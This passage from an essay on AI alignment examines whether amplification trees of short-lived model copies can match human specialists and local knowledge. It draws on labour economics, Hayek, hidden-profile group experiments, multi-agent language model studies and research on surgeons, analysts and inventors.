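Some specialties exist for reasons other than efficiency. Diehl and Preisendörfer argue that social norms and power also determine who does what, and that it is often unclear which arrangement is efficient. The objection's first premise is that organizations outperform individuals largely because they have specialists. The prevalence of specialists is therefore weak evidence for this premise, which needs support from measured gains.

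### Learning as a fixed cost

In *The Wealth of Nations*, specialists get better through practice. Rosen (1983), in *Specialization and Human Capital*, gave a reason to specialize that holds even if practice makes no difference. Learning a skill often takes the same investment however much one uses it afterward, so people get the most from that investment by learning one skill and using it all the time.

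Mukoyama and Şahin (2005), in *Specialization and Human Capital in Search Equilibrium*, reduce the argument to two tasks, X and Y. A worker has one unit of working time and earns a wage w for it on either task. Learning one skill costs c<sub>S</sub>, and learning both costs more, c<sub>G</sub>. The payoffs are then

specialist: w − c<sub>S</sub>

generalist: w − c<sub>G</sub>.

A generalist earns no more than a specialist, because the skill for Y goes unused during time spent on X, so everyone specializes.

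Uncertainty can reverse this result, as the economist Kevin Murphy observed in 1986. Suppose that after the training is over, chance decides which of the two tasks will pay w, and the other pays nothing. A specialist now expects only w/2, while a generalist can always do the task that pays. The generalist does better whenever

c<sub>G</sub> − c<sub>S</sub> < w/2.

Copying makes a generalist much more attractive. One copy of a model can work on X while another works on Y, so neither skill has to lie idle. With N copies, the developer pays for training once and collects wages N times, and the condition becomes

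c<sub>G</sub> − c<sub>S</sub> < Nw/2.

For a thousand copies, a second skill is worth learning even if it costs up to a thousand times as much as a single human worker could justify spending. People rarely become both tax lawyers and turbine engineers, largely because the second career would take years to learn and leave the first unused. That reason doesn't apply to a model that a developer trains once and runs a million times.

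Specialization might still help for a different reason, since a model that is good at many things may be less good at each of them. *The Wealth of Agents* (2026), a theoretical paper on developers who build AI agents, shows how much the outcome depends on the assumed tradeoff. Suppose a developer has a budget of 10. If the squares of the skill levels can add up to at most 10 squared, the developer can have one skill at 10 or two at about 7.1. If the skill levels themselves can add up to at most 10, two equal skills reach only 5 each. The paper uses the first rule, and developers then build generalists under its main payment scheme. It acknowledges that the second rule can support specialization under the same scheme.

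All this concerns skills the model already has when the copies start work. For a skill H lacks, the tree is in the worst position Rosen's argument allows, because each copy uses what it learns on only one question. But a copy has one advantage over Murphy's worker. It learns only after seeing its question, so it never trains for the wrong job.

### The cost of putting the pieces together

Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far people divide their work, even if narrower work is better. Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that the cost of combining specialists' work usually limits specialization before the market does. They use this cost to explain why the several pin factories in Smith's England didn't merge and divide the work further. Pins were cheap to ship, so the market was probably large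 enough for them to do so.

Their workers all start out identical, just as copies do. Making one product takes a large number of tasks, all of them necessary, and the n members of a team divide these equally. Each member has one unit of time. Someone who works alone spreads it over all the tasks, while a member of a team of ten can give each of their own tasks ten times as much attention. Workers spend part of this time getting better at the task and the rest doing it. If skill grows with learning time raised to the power θ, the best plan is to spend a share θ/(1 + θ) of the time on learning, and output per member is

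B(n) = a n<sup>θ</sup>,

where a depends on how much general knowledge the workers have. With θ = 0.5, workers spend a third of their time learning, and each member of a team of 100 produces ten times as much as someone working alone.

Coordination costs per member, C(n), also rise with n. The team should grow until the gain from one more member equals the added cost. If coordination costs λn per member, the best size is

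n* = (θa/λ)<sup>1/(1 − θ)</sup>.

With θ = 0.5 again, halving λ quadruples the best team size. Better general knowledge increases a and has a similar effect. Becker and Murphy use this effect of knowledge to explain why perhaps 15 percent of physicians were specialists in the nineteenth century, while more than 75 percent of American physicians were by the time they wrote.

The model only partly supports critics of amplification. It shows that workers who start out identical can still gain a great deal from specialization because they learn different things, but copies lack the time to do this.

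In Becker and Murphy's model, however, short-lived workers can make up for lost learning time by specializing more narrowly. If each worker lasts one hour instead of a 2,000-hour year but takes on a two-thousandth as many tasks, each task gets as much learning as before. The team needs 2,000 times as many workers but the same total hours, and the only loss is the extra coordination. This works because Becker and Murphy assume that people can divide tasks without limit. Applied to thinking, that assumption is close to the factored cognition hypothesis, so the model can't be evidence for the hypothesis.

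Their own examples show what happens when work is hard to divide. A historian who studied only three or four years of the past would know them extremely well, but could make little sense of them without constantly consulting historians of the years before and after. Historians therefore choose longer and more self-contained periods. Most pediatricians don't specialize in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. But specialists in liver disease and cancer are worth the trouble, because treating those diseases takes so much knowledge.

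Becker and Murphy's coordination costs include shirking and hold-ups, where a worker whose part is indispensable demands a larger share. Copies of one model with no pay to argue over should largely avoid both. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that AI agents might cut coordination costs dramatically, which would let one firm hold a much wider set of capabilities. But Becker and Murphy also count misleading messages and breakdowns where one worker's part doesn't fit another's, and a shared purpose doesn't prevent these.

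*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) treats coordination as a separate skill. In its example economy, every worker has some level of ability at coding, writing and coordinating, and a firm can run any number of copies of an AI agent, each using the same amount of compute. A worker's coordinating ability determines how its productivity changes as the firm grows. Running more copies therefore doesn't help a firm whose agent coordinates badly, because every copy is equally bad at it. *The Wealth of Agents* leaves coordination overhead out of its welfare comparison but acknowledges that splitting a task, passing messages and recombining the results can cancel the gain from using specialist agents, as some of its own empirical comparisons show.

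### Questions that go up the tree

Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) describes a firm organized as a tree of questions. Workers run into both common and rare kinds of problems, and learning to solve any kind takes time. It would be wasteful for every worker to learn a kind that comes up once a year, so workers learn the common kinds and pass the rest to a helper, who has learned the rare ones and only answers questions. In a larger firm, a helper who is stuck can pass the problem up to someone who knows more.

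Suppose that a worker takes one unit of time over each problem and can solve a share F of them. The remaining share, 1 − F, goes to the helper. Each question takes up h units of the helper's time, whether or not the helper knows the answer. A helper can then serve

n = 1/(h(1 − F))

workers. If h = 0.1 and 1 − F = 0.2, that makes 50. Fifty workers with a problem each produce ten questions, and ten questions at a tenth of a unit each fill the helper's time exactly.

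Suppose the workers can solve 80 percent of problems and the helper 95 percent. If all 51 people worked alone, they would solve about 41 problems per unit of time. With the helper answering questions, they would solve 47.5. Bringing everyone up to the helper's level would raise that number only to about 48.5 and require training 51 experts instead of one.

Rosen's fixed cost explains the result. The rare knowledge raises the share of problems an expert can solve from 80 to 95 percent, so an expert working alone needs it for only 15 problems in a hundred. As a helper, the same expert uses it on 7.5 problems per unit of time, 50 times as often, because the workers handle the problems that don't need expertise.

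Garicano's argument depends on knowledge being hard to write down or to locate. If the helper could put the answers in a manual, the workers would look them up. If workers could see at once who could solve a problem, they could take it straight to that person, but people often have to try a problem to find out whether they can solve it.

HCH has much the same structure as a hierarchy of managers and workers. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which builds on Garicano and allows either a human or an AI to fill each post, counts the people at each level by multiplying the spans (numbers of direct reports) above it. With a span of 50, one person at the top has 50 managers and 2,500 workers below. Similarly, if a copy of H puts one question to each of 50 other copies, and each of those does the same, there are 2,500 copies two levels down.

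However, questions move in opposite directions in the two systems. In Garicano's firm, many workers share one expert, and they pass a question up until it reaches someone who knows enough to answer it. In HCH, H receives the question at the top and passes questions down to copies who know exactly what H knows. This gives H more thinking time but no new expertise. Ten copies working for one hour each add ten hours to the one H had.

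Whether time is enough depends on why the question is hard. Some questions take a long time to answer. One lawyer would need months to check 3,000 contracts for a certain clause, but 3,000 copies of the lawyer could do it in an hour. Other questions depend on knowledge that H doesn't have, and more hours help with those only if the copies can use them to find or rebuild the knowledge.

### Hierarchies with AI in them

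The closest formal counterpart to this contrast is *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which adds AI to Garicano's hierarchy. The model starts with people who have different levels of knowledge, then adds a technology that turns computing power into AI agents that all have the same fixed knowledge. A firm can use either people or agents to work on problems or to help others with them.

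Ide and Talamàs note that no firm will use AI agents as both workers and helpers. An AI helper can solve only the problems an AI worker can, so it can't answer any question the worker passes to it. If agents that solve 80 percent of problems replaced all 51 people in the example above, they would solve 40.8 problems per unit of time working alone. If one of them became a helper, the total would drop to 40, because the helper would stop producing and couldn't help the others solve more.

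This result counts against HCH only if a problem can't be broken into easier ones. In the model, an agent can solve a problem if its knowledge exceeds the problem's difficulty, and neither more time nor splitting the problem changes either quantity. The model therefore leaves out the method HCH relies on, since splitting problems is all that a tree of copies does. Still, the result implies that any advantage from asking a copy must come from turning the question into easier ones, because passing it on unchanged achieves nothing, however many levels the tree has.

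Ide and Talamàs are otherwise optimistic about copying. They argue that AI, unlike earlier automation, can learn tacit knowledge from examples, and that any number of copies can then use that knowledge at the same time, whereas a human expert can be in only one meeting at once. They also cite 2023 results in which GPT-4, a general model, beat a model trained specifically on financial data at various finance tasks. If H is a general model of this kind, it may start with much of what human organizations have to get from specialists.

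Knowledge has a single scale in that model, so an agent who knows more can solve every problem that a less knowledgeable agent can. Real colleagues know different things, so Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *The Turing Valley*, give each agent two kinds of knowledge, and a problem requires enough of both. A second opinion can then help even when neither agent knows more overall.

In a simple example, one agent has a skill of 0.9 in law and 0.5 in engineering, and a second agent has the reverse. Each problem has a law difficulty and an engineering difficulty, spread evenly over all combinations from 0 to 1, and an agent solves it if its skills match both. Each agent alone solves 45 percent of problems. If each passes its failures to the other, they solve 65 percent. If they can also work on the same problem, with one doing the law and the other the engineering, they solve 81 percent. Two copies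 of the same agent solve 45 percent, whether or not they combine what they know.

Going from 65 to 81 percent requires someone to separate the legal part of the problem from the engineering part. So splitting problems and employing specialists can each make the other more valuable. The two agents would gain far less if they couldn't divide problems. In this example, identical copies gain nothing from the division itself, so any gain would again have to come from having more time.

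Agents also make mistakes that someone has to catch. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds this to Garicano's model. In the paper's version, AI sometimes produces wrong answers that look right, and only a person who knows the field can tell. As the AI improves, the number of workers per expert first falls and later rises in all four arrangements studied. When AI takes over routine work, for example, the firm at first needs fewer workers but about as many experts as before. Later, better-trained workers refer so few problems that each expert can serve more workers.

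The result is theoretical, but if its assumption about checking holds for trees, then on any subject H doesn't already know, the copies that check an answer need the same briefing as the copies that wrote it.

### What learning costs per problem

Suppose a specialist spends 10,000 hours learning a field and then solves 50,000 problems over a career. That averages 12 minutes of learning per problem.

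Now suppose someone could copy the specialist after training, and 1,000 copies each solved 50,000 problems. The 10,000 hours of training would be spread over 50 million problems, or 0.72 seconds per problem. Smith's pin factory could not save time this way, because every new pin maker had to learn the trade.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) estimates that it costs roughly €433,000 to train one senior expert. This includes four years of study, the salary given up during that time, and five hours a week of further learning over twenty working years. The experts bore 93 percent of the cost. Spread over 50,000 problems, the total comes to about €8.70 per problem, and over 50 million, to less than one cent.

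An amplification tree gets this saving for everything H knew at the start. For anything else, each copy has to learn during its session. Suppose a session lasts 60 minutes and a question needs a 40-minute briefing. Each copy then has 20 minutes left for work, so the tree pays for three hours of sessions to get one hour of work. In general, the cost of an hour of work is

S/(S − b)

hours, where S is the length of the session and b the length of the briefing. With a 55-minute briefing, it is twelve hours.

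*GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, contains a similar tradeoff. Training a larger model is a fixed cost. A smaller model with less training than a task requires can still do the task, but only by using much more computing power every time. In both cases, less learning beforehand means using more resources on each problem, and more in total if there are many problems.

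With AI copies, a builder can reduce the waste in a way that no human organization can. One copy reads the briefing, the builder saves its state, and a thousand copies continue from there. The 40 minutes are then spread across all thousand copies, which is Rosen's argument on a small scale.

If the briefing takes 90 minutes, the formula no longer gives a meaningful answer, because every copy's session ends before it starts work. Adding more copies doesn't help. Saving a copy's state doesn't help either if the limit applies to everything that copy has been through, since no copy finishes the briefing. When b reaches S, the weak form of the objection, which is about overhead, becomes the strong form.

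### Dividing the briefing as well as the work

The obvious remedy is a longer session. An eight-hour session with a 90-minute briefing leaves six and a half hours for work, so each hour of work takes less than an hour and a quarter of session time. But longer sessions give up some of the benefits of the time limit, which are cheap training examples and easier oversight.

Otherwise, a decomposition must divide the briefing too. Splitting the work into a hundred pieces doesn't help if each piece still requires the full 90 minutes of background. Suppose instead that three copies each read a different 30 minutes of it and write a summary that takes ten minutes to read. A fourth copy can read all three summaries in half an hour and have half an hour left to work.

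If a copy can condense 40 minutes of reading into eight, each layer of summaries lets the tree cover five times as much material. With six layers, about 20,000 copies could condense more than 10,000 hours of reading into 40 minutes, a reduction of more than 15,000-fold. That much compression may lose nothing when the task is to search records for one date, since each copy knows what to look for, but it would lose nearly all of a specialist's education.

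So the summaries must leave out only what the question doesn't need, but it is hard to know what that is. A detail in the first half hour of a briefing may look unimportant until one reads another detail in the third half hour. By then the copy that saw the first detail has finished, and the copy that reads the summaries sees neither detail. The historian whose work takes three or four years faces this problem.

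*The Division of Understanding* (2026), a paper on specialization and democracy, starts from the idea that someone has to resolve the interdependencies between the parts of a job before specialists can take over those parts. Two engineering teams can each design half of a bridge without understanding the other half, once someone has fixed where the halves meet and what load each must carry.

In a tree, a copy of H has to find that meeting point within one session. The whole briefing doesn't fit in a session, so the copy must decide how to divide the problem using an outline or other copies' reports. Each part must require less than a session of background, and whoever combines the answers must be able to do so without going back through all the material in the parts. In many established fields, people have found such divisions and written them into textbooks and standards. In a new field,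 finding them may take the long familiarity that copies lack.

Copies can divide reading in this way, but practice is harder to divide, because two copies that each practice a task for 45 minutes aren't equivalent to one that has practiced it for 90.

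## Local knowledge: Hayek's argument and experiments on scattered information

All these calculations assume that somebody can write the briefing. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that nobody can write down much of the knowledge an economy depends on. He was arguing against central planning, and his objection was that no planner knows everybody's resources, skills and wants. If one did, finding the best use for those resources and skills would be a problem in logic. Instead, each person has bits of this knowledge, which are often incomplete and sometimes contradict what other people believe.

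### Why a center can't simply collect the facts

Hayek granted that a panel of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. He was more interested in local knowledge, such as knowing that a machine stands idle part of the day or that a surplus stock could cover an interruption in supplies. A shipper may make a living just from knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. None of this knowledge follows from general rules, and people spend much of their working lives learning it after their formal training.

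Statistics leave out such knowledge. A total treats things as alike even when they differ in location or quality, and a decision may depend on those differences. A planner who knows that the merchant fleet has 50,000 tons of spare capacity still doesn't know whether a ship in Lisbon can take a load on Tuesday.

The facts also go out of date. Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change. A factory keeps running because people adjust to small surprises every day, for example by switching suppliers at once when one fails to deliver. He concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make such decisions.

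That person still needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek argued that prices supply it. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way, the price rises and users of tin use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, so the adjustment spreads to people who don't use tin.

One number is enough here because tin users don't need to know why tin is scarce, but other decisions require more information. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine one agent who knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another who knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 percent, whichever type it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates and have to share the connector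 types to find out whether they match.

In a test with language models on 60 problems of this kind, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer on 44 problems, and passing the underlying specifications to a single reader gave the right answer on all 60. Estimates were enough for a different task, in which three sensors gave independent noisy readings of the same machine. So a copy in a tree can safely report a summary when its fact bears on the answer by itself, but not when the fact matters only when combined with something another copy has seen.

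### What it costs to pass on a fact

Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, redefine Hayek's distinction by the cost of passing knowledge on. Knowledge is general if that cost is low and specific if it is high, with every degree in between. Prices and quantities are easy to pass on, but the quirks of a particular machine usually aren't. The recipient must understand the knowledge well enough to act on it, so buying a physics textbook doesn't count as a transfer of physics, and much scientific knowledge is specific too.

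To make a good decision, the person with the authority to decide needs the relevant knowledge. An organization can either bring that person the knowledge or give the authority to someone who already has it. Jensen and Meckling think researchers and designers of information systems have paid far more attention to moving knowledge than to moving authority.

They also explain why a fact can be hard to pass on even if it takes only a sentence to state. After something has gone wrong, it is often obvious that one remark would have prevented it, but somebody would have had to know beforehand to make it. Suppose a foreman knows a thousand things about a plant and needs a minute to explain each. If nobody knows which one matters, the foreman has to explain all thousand, which takes almost 17 hours instead of a minute, and the listener will never use most of it.

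### What somebody has to tell an amplification tree

No copy in a tree walks through the plant, so somebody has to supply the local facts, or a copy has to get them through a tool such as a camera or a message to the foreman. Unlike the skill stored in H's brain, these facts are easy to put into words, and the foreman could state each one if he knew somebody needed it.

Jensen and Meckling point out that people on the spot also often gain knowledge as a by-product of work they would have done anyway. An operator who runs a machine for a month learns its quirks without trying. A series of copies could run the same machine by remote control, but each would know only what earlier copies had thought worth writing down.

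Christiano replies that amplification need only learn a good policy for using data. This works well when a copy knows what to ask. Chu and Shen measured how much asking helps. One agent had a manual that gave a yes-or-no decision for each of K error codes, and another agent knew which code had come up. If the agent with the manual must speak first, it has to send about K bits to be sure of covering the right code. If the other agent asks first, the question takes log<sub>2</sub> K bits and the answer takes one. For 64 codes, asking first takes seven bits in total instead of 64.

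Their experiment limited messages to 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Two small open models got all 100 cases right when they asked first, but only 74 when the manual holder sent as many entries as would fit. Asking first had no advantage if the manual holder could compress the whole table into one message. But with 1,024 entries, the model that received the compressed table got only 22 of 25 cases right. It got all 25 when the researchers let it reason for longer.

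In an amplification tree, a copy always receives a question before it answers anything. In that respect, a tree suits this kind of problem better than a meeting does. However, the agent in the experiment knew which code to ask about. Suppose instead that a tree is planning a night shift that will run hot machines at midnight, and the foreman knows that the ventilation switches off at ten. No copy thinks to ask about ventilation, and the foreman doesn't know about the plan to run the machines.

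A good policy for using data could partly deal with this by having the copies show the foreman a draft of the plan and ask what would go wrong with it. That gives part of the decision to the person with the knowledge, as Jensen and Meckling recommend. The tree then depends on having a foreman with time to read its plans.

### Prices among people who want the same thing

Unlike Hayek's traders, who have different interests, copies of H all want the same thing, so it isn't obvious that they would have any use for prices. The question came up after John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and predicted that it would share the failings of real bureaucracies.

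Wei Dai objected that economists trace the inefficiencies of firms and markets to people having different interests. He argued that if everyone had the same goals, most of these inefficiencies would disappear from the theory, and it would be hard to explain why large hierarchical firms exist. Wentworth thought this left out the difficulty of working out whose contribution led to which result. He had worked at startups of about twenty people who seemed to want the same thing and didn't try to claim undue credit, yet they had plenty of coordination problems. He argued that a price would help such a group decide what to produce even if nobody needed an incentive.

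Ben Pace supported this with an example from his household. Early in the pandemic, the housemates spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeout food and walks with friends. They then replaced the rules with a charge. Anyone could do as they liked if they estimated the risk in microcovids (one-in-a-million chances of catching Covid) and paid the house a dollar for each. To set the rate, they estimated what an infection would cost each housemate, added up the estimates and divided by a million. Someone who wanted to go to a 30-microcovid dinner only had to decide whether it was worth $30. Even though the housemates trusted each other to report honestly, the charge saved most of the negotiating.

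Pace's colleagues also quoted each other prices for favors such as staying late for a meeting. Sometimes he was sure a request made sense, but the other person's price was much higher than he expected because the favor would inconvenience them in a way he hadn't known about.

Hayek's essay supports Wentworth and Pace on this. He argued that even a single mind with all the data for a small economy would not rethink everything after each change. It would assign each resource a number representing its importance and adjust those numbers. Such numbers would therefore save effort even if there were no conflict of interest to settle.

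Dai agreed that prices can save work among honest people with common goals. He doubted that this mattered much for HCH, which in theory has an unlimited supply of free labor. He wanted to know why common goals and free labor together wouldn't overcome the problems of human organizations.

Free labor is enough for Hayek's single mind, which already has the facts and only needs to think them through, but it doesn't supply facts that the thinkers lack. The other housemates couldn't have worked out by reasoning alone how much one of them wanted to go to that dinner. Copies of H have the same wants, so a tree has little of that kind to discover. But a copy that has spent its session on one part of a problem knows how hard that part was, and the copy that divides up the remaining sessions needs to know that too. In any tree of limited size, some sort of internal price could help pass this information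 on.

### Groups of people with scattered facts

People with common goals don't reliably tell each other what they know, which makes the copies' common goals less of an advantage. Stasser and Titus (1985) tested this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students met in groups of four to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. The rest of each profile was neutral.

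Some groups received the full profiles. In the others, each member saw all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good ones, with a different two for each person. In one version, each member also saw all of B's good points but only one of B's bad ones. Together, the members still had enough information to see that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83 percent chose A, compared with 18 percent of the 38 groups with scattered facts. In the version that favored B, discussion made things worse, raising B's support from 61 percent of members to 75 percent. The experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information.

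Stasser and Titus explain this partly by arithmetic. The more people know a fact, the more likely it is that somebody will bring it up. If each person mentions any given fact with a probability of 0.3, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30 percent of the time, but a fact known to all four comes up

1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> = 0.76,

or 76 percent of the time. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their existing preference.

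Copies would avoid some of this because they can keep their text in front of them, while the students had to hand back the profiles before the discussion and work from memory. But the experiment was easier than Hayek's problem in one respect, since every student knew the group was choosing a president and could tell that a candidate's good points were relevant.

According to *Consilience* (2026), a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same pattern across hidden-profile studies. Groups talked much more about what everyone knew than about what only one member knew, and they reached the right answer less often than groups in which every member had all the facts.

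Better procedure helps a group decide, even when it comes from someone who doesn't know the answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a similar task, choosing among job candidates. Some groups shared a language model facilitator that summarized the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against a hasty consensus. It had no information about the candidates beyond what members wrote. Groups without it agreed on the best candidate 32.6 percent of the time, and groups with it 56.5 percent. A copy of H could do the same job without any specialist knowledge. But groups with the facilitator still brought up on average only 2.3 of the six facts about the best candidate that a single member held, compared with 1.7 in groups without one.

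### Language models with scattered facts

A team of language-model agents resembles a tree more closely than a group of students does. The agents are often copies of one model with the same goal, differing only in what each has read. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for such teams. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four are told that a bridge leads to West City. One is also told that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. An agent needs both facts to rule out the bridge.

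Across 15 models, teams with scattered facts were right 30.1 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | Own facts only, before discussion | After discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 was better than people at using a full set of facts and worse at assembling one. The size of the gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the tasks: they wrote most of them with GPT-4.1 and kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with some missing. All 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier. The scores therefore don't measure how often a team of current models would fail at ordinary work, but they help identify what causes the failures.

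The agents mostly failed to bring up what they knew. When Li and colleagues made every agent disclose all its facts in its first message, GPT-4.1's score on 18 tasks rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent. A milder procedure raised the score to 80 percent without anyone telling the agents that their information differed. Each agent had to share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong before the team could decide. A builder would have to write such a procedure only once, and every copy in a tree could follow it.

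*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared groups of people with groups of models on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. When only one member had picked a certain card, the groups of people almost always mentioned that card early, but the groups of models often agreed on an answer before any member had mentioned it.

Disclosing everything is much harder when agents work from real documents than when each has only a few private facts. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) made team problems out of contracts, financial filings, medical papers and software, and identified for each problem a smallest set of facts sufficient for the right decision. A coordinator questioned the participants one at a time and then decided, much as a copy in a tree does with its subquestions. Over eight models, the success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower when the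 facts were spread over a team than when one model had them all. It fell another 19.9 points when the participants had to find the facts in the documents themselves. Not all of that second drop comes from teamwork, since a single model would also have had to search.

One of their follow-up experiments bears on Christiano's reply. In 59 finance problems, they gave one participant all the needed facts but one. The coordinator nearly always questioned the right people, but it asked about something specific, and the participant often answered only that question and left out other relevant facts. A procedure in which everybody spoke in turn about the whole problem did 31.4 points better, compared with 17.8 points better when each participant had only one fact. Replacing the coordinator's question with a simple invitation to contribute removed the extra loss.

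Those participants knew what decision the team was trying to make. A copy that works on its piece without knowing the larger problem has even less reason to volunteer a fact. The builder could tell every copy about the larger problem, but then background would take up more of each session.

Asking everyone to report everything can also make a team less successful. In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave source documents to participants who had none of the needed facts, and these participants sent messages about what they had read. The decision maker had the needed facts either way, but the team's success rate was 21.2 percent with those messages and 68.9 percent when the researchers deleted them and left the rest alone.

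A shared memory doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody has to decide what goes into it. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) concludes that a group of models can't safely keep facts just because they are rare or on topic. It also warns against treating repetition as evidence when the sources aren't independent, and copies of one H that have all read the same note are hardly independent at all.

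Even when every agent knows which information is relevant, the team still has to combine it. In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 copies of one model. For one of their three models, they compared the teams with a single agent that had all the data. The success rates of teams of two were 15 to 49 percent lower than the single agent's. For teams of 50, they were 80 to 100 percent lower on the two harder kinds of task. The agents often exchanged enough information but failed to compute the answer from it.

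A tree might do better on such tasks. Liu and colleagues let the agents organize themselves and counted a task as solved only if every agent gave the full answer. In a tree, only the copy at the top has to give it. Their best model was still right more than 40 percent of the time with 100 agents on the simplest tasks, where one agent can collect partial results from the others and combine them. Sorting is harder to do this way, because where an item belongs depends on what all the other agents have.

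Training may reduce some of these losses. Park and colleagues trained a small model to act as both coordinator and participants on contract problems, and rewarded it only for the quality of the final decision. It learned to ask short questions and to question every participant. Before training, it had questioned everyone in 80.6 percent of cases. Its score on new problems of the same kind rose from 12 to 22 percent. This is modest evidence for Christiano's view that a system can learn a policy for gathering facts without anyone specifying it. On merger agreements, which were not in its training, the model also questioned everyone, but its score rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 percent.

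## Studies of specialists at work in firms, hospitals and laboratories

The agents in these experiments had only just read their facts, whereas people in firms work with theirs for years. Researchers have used hospital records, patents and bank logs to estimate how those years affect performance. Experience in one place or with one partner improves it noticeably, but people who do the same narrow task every day can end up slower than people who vary their work.

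### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Heart surgeons in Pennsylvania are an unusually good test case for local knowledge. Most contracted with hospitals rather than being employed by one, and in an average quarter about 30 percent operated at two or more. A surgeon brought the same training and skill to each hospital but worked with different nurses and technicians, whom the hospital employed. If results depended only on the surgeon's own skill, recent practice at one hospital should have helped just as much at another.

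Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, examined more than 38,000 bypass operations that 203 surgeons performed at 43 hospitals in 1994 and 1995. They published the study in 2006 as *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*. For each patient, they related the odds of dying in the hospital to the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done there in the previous quarter and the number done elsewhere, after allowing for how ill the patient was. Without the terms for the patient's condition, their estimate was roughly

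log-odds of death = constant − 0.0111 × (operations here) − 0.0007 × (operations elsewhere).

A patient's odds of dying were about 20 percent lower if the surgeon had done 20 more operations at the same hospital. If the surgeon had done 20 more operations at other hospitals, the odds were only 1.4 percent lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The pattern hardly changed when Huckman and Pisano adjusted for the past death rates of the surgeon and the hospital, so it doesn't simply reflect good surgeons being busier.

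The estimate for operations elsewhere is imprecise, and some of that experience may well carry over. But if the two kinds of experience were equally useful, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 percent of the time.

Huckman and Pisano also calculated what would happen if every surgeon operated only at the hospital where they already did most of their work. Just over 1,400 patients a year would have to go to a different hospital, and deaths in the state would fall by about 12 a year, from 598. The calculation assumes that surgeons and hospitals are otherwise equally good.

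The most natural explanation is that surgeons get to know a hospital's staff, equipment and routines. Another is that a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients can demand its best nurses. To test the second explanation, Huckman and Pisano added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations as a measure of influence. Experience at the hospital still mattered, but the difference between its effect and that of experience elsewhere became much less certain, partly because busy surgeons also tend to have a large share.

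Their data can't show whether surgeons and staff learned to work together or suited each other from the start. A hospital may also send more patients to surgeons who do well there. Using the previous quarter's operations reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

In *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, Chen (2021) studied two heart procedures using claims from Medicare, the US insurance program for older people. She measured how much the doctor who performed the procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient during the hospital stay. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 14 percent. All of these doctors were already trained, so the difference comes from something they learned about each other by working together.

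### Analysts who change firms

Surgery is manual work, but security analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares, which is closer to what a tree might do. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, followed star analysts who changed employers. An earlier version by Groysberg and Nanda (2004) used records of analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

On average, the stars' performance dropped as soon as they moved and stayed lower for at least five years. It fell most among those who went to a less capable firm and those who went alone. Stars who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. Those who moved to a more capable firm, or brought colleagues with them, showed no significant decline.

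These results also fit best under local knowledge. An analyst who moves to another firm alone keeps everything they know about an industry, but loses the colleagues who knew which questions to pass on and whom to ask. However, analysts who moved to better firms may have lost as much as the others but had better support to make up for it.

The analysts also chose to move. Analysts become stars partly through luck, so their performance tends to fall afterward whether or not they change jobs. Luck doesn't easily explain why analysts who brought colleagues did better than those who came alone, but firms may hire a whole team only when they are especially confident in it. These comparisons also don't show how much a good handover memo would have helped.

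Other skills may transfer more easily between workplaces. *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, suggests that hair stylists and restaurant chefs can take their expertise and devoted customers with them when they move.

### Inventors who lose a partner

When a collaborator dies young, the collaboration usually ends for reasons unrelated to how well it was going, so researchers can avoid much of the problem with studying people who choose to move. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, linked US patents to tax records and identified 4,714 inventors who had died at 60 or younger. They matched each with a living inventor born in the same year who had applied for the same number of patents. They then compared 14,150 co-inventors of those who died with 13,350 co-inventors of the living matches.

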